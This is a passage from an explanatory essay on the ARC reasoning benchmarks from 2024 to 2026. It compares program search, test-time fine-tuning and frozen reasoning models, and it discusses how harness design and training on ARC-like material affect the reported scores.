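- scoring 50% on ARC requires at least a little learning on each puzzle;
- choosing among a few thousand programs is not, by itself, that learning;
- a frozen model never learns anything from its prompt.

He rejects the third. A rough calculation supports the second, because picking one program out of 8,000 supplies at most 13 bits of information (2¹³ is 8,192), much less than it takes to specify even a short Python program. GPT-4o had to supply the rest. Some of that must have come from its general training, and the calculation can't show how much came from reading the examples. OpenAI could also have collected the public tasks, which were available online, though Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely that memorized answers explain much of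 the score.

Chollet saw the result as support for his own position. In a reply that a commenter quotes under Greenblatt's post, he says that generating many programs, running each one and keeping those that work is program synthesis, with the language model guiding the search. Another commenter objects that if any use of a Python interpreter counts, the claim that AI needs symbolic methods means very little. A third answers that a language model could still disprove the claim by scoring highly while writing its answers directly. Cole's system wrote its answers directly and went on to lead the 2024 contest, though it scored well below what the grand prize required.

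The two systems are hard to rank. Greenblatt used more than 1,000 times as much computing per puzzle as earlier entries. According to a commenter, Cole indicated on X that a months-old version of his system had beaten Greenblatt's leaderboard score on the public tasks. ARC Prize later listed Greenblatt's method at 43%, with 2,048 programs per task.

### Combining programs and direct answers

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), the Cornell-led team whose model the MIT researchers borrowed, compared the two approaches more directly in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They use "induction" for finding an explicit program and running it, and "transduction" for predicting the output grid straight from the examples. They trained networks for both on puzzles generated from Python programs, and added test-time fine-tuning to the transductive one. According to Cole and Osman,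 induction did better on precise, symbolic puzzles, transduction did better on perceptual ones, and the two worked well together. The MIT group's score had also risen when they added a program-writing system.

Cole and Osman take the Cornell results as strong support for TTFT. But program-writing did better on some puzzles, which should not have happened if ARC were perceptual throughout. This split between the two methods fits Chollet's advice to combine them, though it does not show that he was right to propose search as the outer layer.

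Jeremy Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a later system that combines them in another way. His earlier solver wrote Python programs, and the new one writes instructions in English. Language models try out each set of instructions on the demonstration pairs, and the best sets become the starting point for new ones. The system keeps the explicit, testable rules that Chollet values but drops the need to express them in code, which was Cole and Osman's main objection to programs.

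## Frozen and adapting models on harder ARC tests, December 2024 to December 2026

In December 2024, a frozen model overtook the systems that trained during the test. OpenAI's o3, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks of the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. Chollet reported that a second configuration, using 172 times as much compute, scored 87.5% (quoted in Willison, 2024). MindsAI's best score that year was 58%, on the private test set.

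Chollet said o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models", and gave GPT-4o's score as 5%. Both models were frozen, so frozen weights alone can't explain why earlier models did so badly.

The difference most likely comes from the reasoning text. Everything a model writes becomes part of what it reads next, so it can propose a rule, check it against the second demonstration pair, find a mismatch and try another. In Cole and Osman's example of the lines, it could write down "choose the thinnest line", reach a pair where that fails, and go back to look for crossings. They wanted this reframing from test-time fine-tuning (TTFT), but here the model corrects itself in the text and its weights don't change. The scores can't show how often o3 worked this way. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the second version of the test, uses "test-time adaptation" broadly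 enough to cover both search and training.

OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 puzzles. OpenAI described them as a tiny fraction of the model's training data, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without them. The larger run passed the 80% Chollet had named to Patel, but whether it met his condition about training aimed at the test depends on whether using those 300 puzzles counts as such training. The organisers publish them for training, and Cole's team used them too.

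### ARC-AGI-2 and the 2025 contest

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids and demonstration pairs, but its tasks were harder for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a human study which found that people could solve all of them without prior training. OpenAI's public release of o3 scored 3%. Chollet had tested a different version in December, so the two scores don't measure one model's decline.

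More reasoning did not obviously help. ARC Prize ran o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, at its highest effort setting. The model returned answers to only 11 of 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks and got 18% of those right. On ARC-AGI-1, it answered 29 of 100 tasks and got 89% of those right. ARC Prize warned against treating these figures as scores because it expected accuracy to fall once the model attempted more of the harder tasks.

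During the 2025 contest, the leaderboard showed scores on semi-private tasks, and ARC Prize (2025) reported private-set results only once, after entries closed. This change stopped contestants from adjusting their systems to the private tasks through repeated submissions, as they might have done in 2024.

NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won with 24.03% at about $0.20 per task. According to NVIDIA, they fine-tuned a model with four billion weights, using synthetic puzzles beforehand and further training at test time. MindsAI, by then part of Tufa Labs, came third with 12.64% on the private set. It had reached 15.42% on the live leaderboard, a difference of roughly three tasks out of 120.

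According to ARC Prize, MindsAI had added new techniques to its training before the contest and combined TTFT with tokenizer dropout, which randomly varies how the software splits text into tokens. The model therefore receives the same grid in several forms and is less likely to depend on one encoding.

These results are good evidence for Cole's approach. Small models that updated their weights at test time scored several times higher than o3, whose weights stayed fixed. But as far as is known, both teams had also prepared their models for ARC much more heavily than OpenAI had prepared o3, and the final scores don't separate the effect of that preparation from the effect of training at test time.

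Some smaller systems come closer to separating them. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, trains a network on a single puzzle, without earlier training or outside data. It solves about 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1, depending on the set of tasks, and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch at test time on the public training puzzles and the evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. After an hour and a half on one graphics card, the network scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

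A network can evidently learn a lot about ARC from very few puzzles. These systems should do well on Chollet's measure of efficiency because they start with little prior knowledge, although their designers still chose architectures that suit grids. Their low scores on ARC-AGI-2 suggest that changing weights is not enough by itself for the harder rules.

Search can also adapt without any network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, which evolves programs by keeping and varying those that describe a puzzle's examples most compactly. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks in about 30 seconds of processor time each. Case and Danger call this comparable to the top three private scores of 2025, though public and private scores aren't directly comparable. Combining AlexNot with NVARC's system gave 31.53%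 on the contest leaderboard, which again supports Chollet's advice to use both networks and search.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to find out by acting and watching what changes. People can solve all the games, but every leading model scored below 1% at launch, according to The Decoder.

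The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, drawn from about 500 members of the public. Because this excludes people who gave up, 100% is a higher standard than average human performance. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Cole and Osman's TTFT does not transfer directly to these games, which have no demonstration pairs to hold out. A system could still train its weights while playing, for example by predicting what each action will do, but it would first have to collect its own examples.

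ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists Cole as adviser and reviewer of StochasticGoose, the Tufa Labs entry that won a preliminary contest in August 2025. Dries Smit was the lead developer. The entry scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels across three private games.

In July 2026, OpenAI found that much of its models' difficulty with ARC-AGI-3 came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol had officially scored 7.8%, although it had already solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two causes.

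The first was that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still read a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not its plans and deductions, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The second was that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model lost the early moves from which it had learned the controls.

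OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarises a long record so that the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI did not report separate scores for the two changes.

This near-tripling is proportionally as large as the gain from TTFT in Cole and Osman's experiment, but no weights changed. The model learned during the game by building up a record it could use. But OpenAI had trained it to work with such a record, so the original harness also made it operate in an unfamiliar way. The experiment shows how much the model loses without its record, but not whether training the weights during a game would have helped further.

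### The same weights, two scores

Later in 2026, ARC Prize began reporting two scores for each model where it could. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model itself writes. The second harness, the provider adapter, lets the model use its developer's system for keeping reasoning and compacting long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results for the first model below, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports those for the other two.

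| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, with 81.2%.

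The table gives GPT-6 Astra's best score in each harness, but at different effort settings. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, so the harness accounts for about 36 percentage points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none", well above the best standard score. If the model writes little private reasoning at that setting, keeping the reasoning can't fully explain the gain. A fuller record of the game probably helps too.

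In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with effort set to "none" but 17.5% at "low". This may be because at "low" the model does some of its reasoning in private text that the harness then discards, while at "none" it has to put more into its visible notes. ARC Prize did not test this explanation.

The notes show some of what the model learned. GPT-6 Astra developed a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, which controls moved them and what to do next. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a coloured mechanism and the second gives its new length. In a separate test where it could run code, the model wrote a program to navigate a maze, then others to handle combat and moving guards and to check its predictions against what happened.

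Here a frozen network wrote the kind of explicit, testable rules that Chollet had expected an outside search program to find, and it did so without the weight updates that Cole and Osman had relied on.

GPT-6 Astra also learned from less experience than people did. At maximum effort with the adapter, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had predicted that models would need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. It now says that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's mechanics.

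The number of actions a model takes is a better measure of experience, in Chollet's sense, than anything in the earlier ARC tests. But it includes only experience inside the game, not the model's earlier training, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how much relevant knowledge the model already had.

### The 2026 contest

On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that this won Chen the first ARC Grand Prize. All the winning systems are open source and run offline, so they did not rely on large commercial models during the test.

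Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. That could mean changing weights, searching, or both, so the scores alone don't show whether the winners used anything like Cole's method. A model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A year earlier, NVARC's four-billion-weight model scored 24.03% on the private tasks.

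Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 and won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Faisal credits the laboratory without naming the people involved, and Cole's role in the 2025 preview does not show that he took part in this win. At the contest's midpoint in June, Tufa's leading entry was The Duck, which ARC Prize (2026) describes as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code. Tufa, which had taken in MindsAI, was therefore using programs to act in these games, although Cole and Osman had preferred to have models answer the grid puzzles directly.

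Alexis Fox and co-authors won first prize for research papers for another way of adapting a model without changing its weights. Their system keeps a complete history of what the model saw and did, and the model searches that history with code. This avoids having to decide in advance which details to keep in a summary.

### Training on ARC-like material

The main objection to the high scores is that AI companies may have trained their models heavily on puzzles and games like ARC's. A frozen model could then appear to adapt when it mostly recognises a familiar kind of problem. ARC Prize found signs of such training in 2025, when it noticed that a model used the correct colours for the digits in ARC grids although the prompt had not mentioned those colours. The Decoder reports that Poetiq, a company that builds ARC solvers around commercial models, found that many of those models did significantly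 worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones. Public puzzles in the training data are a likely cause.

Chollet expected companies to target the newer test too. In a quotation posted to a discussion that includes intenex, he recalls predicting that a leading model would master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, "though it depends on how much it gets explicitly targeted". GPT-6 Astra took about six months. General ability may have grown faster than he expected, OpenAI may have targeted the test, or both.

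Keeping tasks hidden does little to prevent this kind of preparation, because a company can generate thousands of similar games without seeing them. Such games would count against a system in Chollet's formula, just like the practice puzzles that Cole's team and NVARC used.

The comparisons between harnesses are harder to explain this way, because GPT-6 Astra had the same weights, and so the same training, when it scored 62.7% and when it scored 98.6%. Practice on ARC-like games could have raised both scores and taught the model what to look for and record. But the model did much worse without access to what it had worked out during the game, so its training had not supplied complete solutions to all the games.

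Cole and Osman also held the earlier training constant when they tested TTFT, but they varied the weights instead of the notes. There is no comparable experiment that adds TTFT to a recent reasoning model's notes and long reasoning while holding its earlier training constant. Such a test would show whether changing the weights still adds anything that notes and long reasoning don't.
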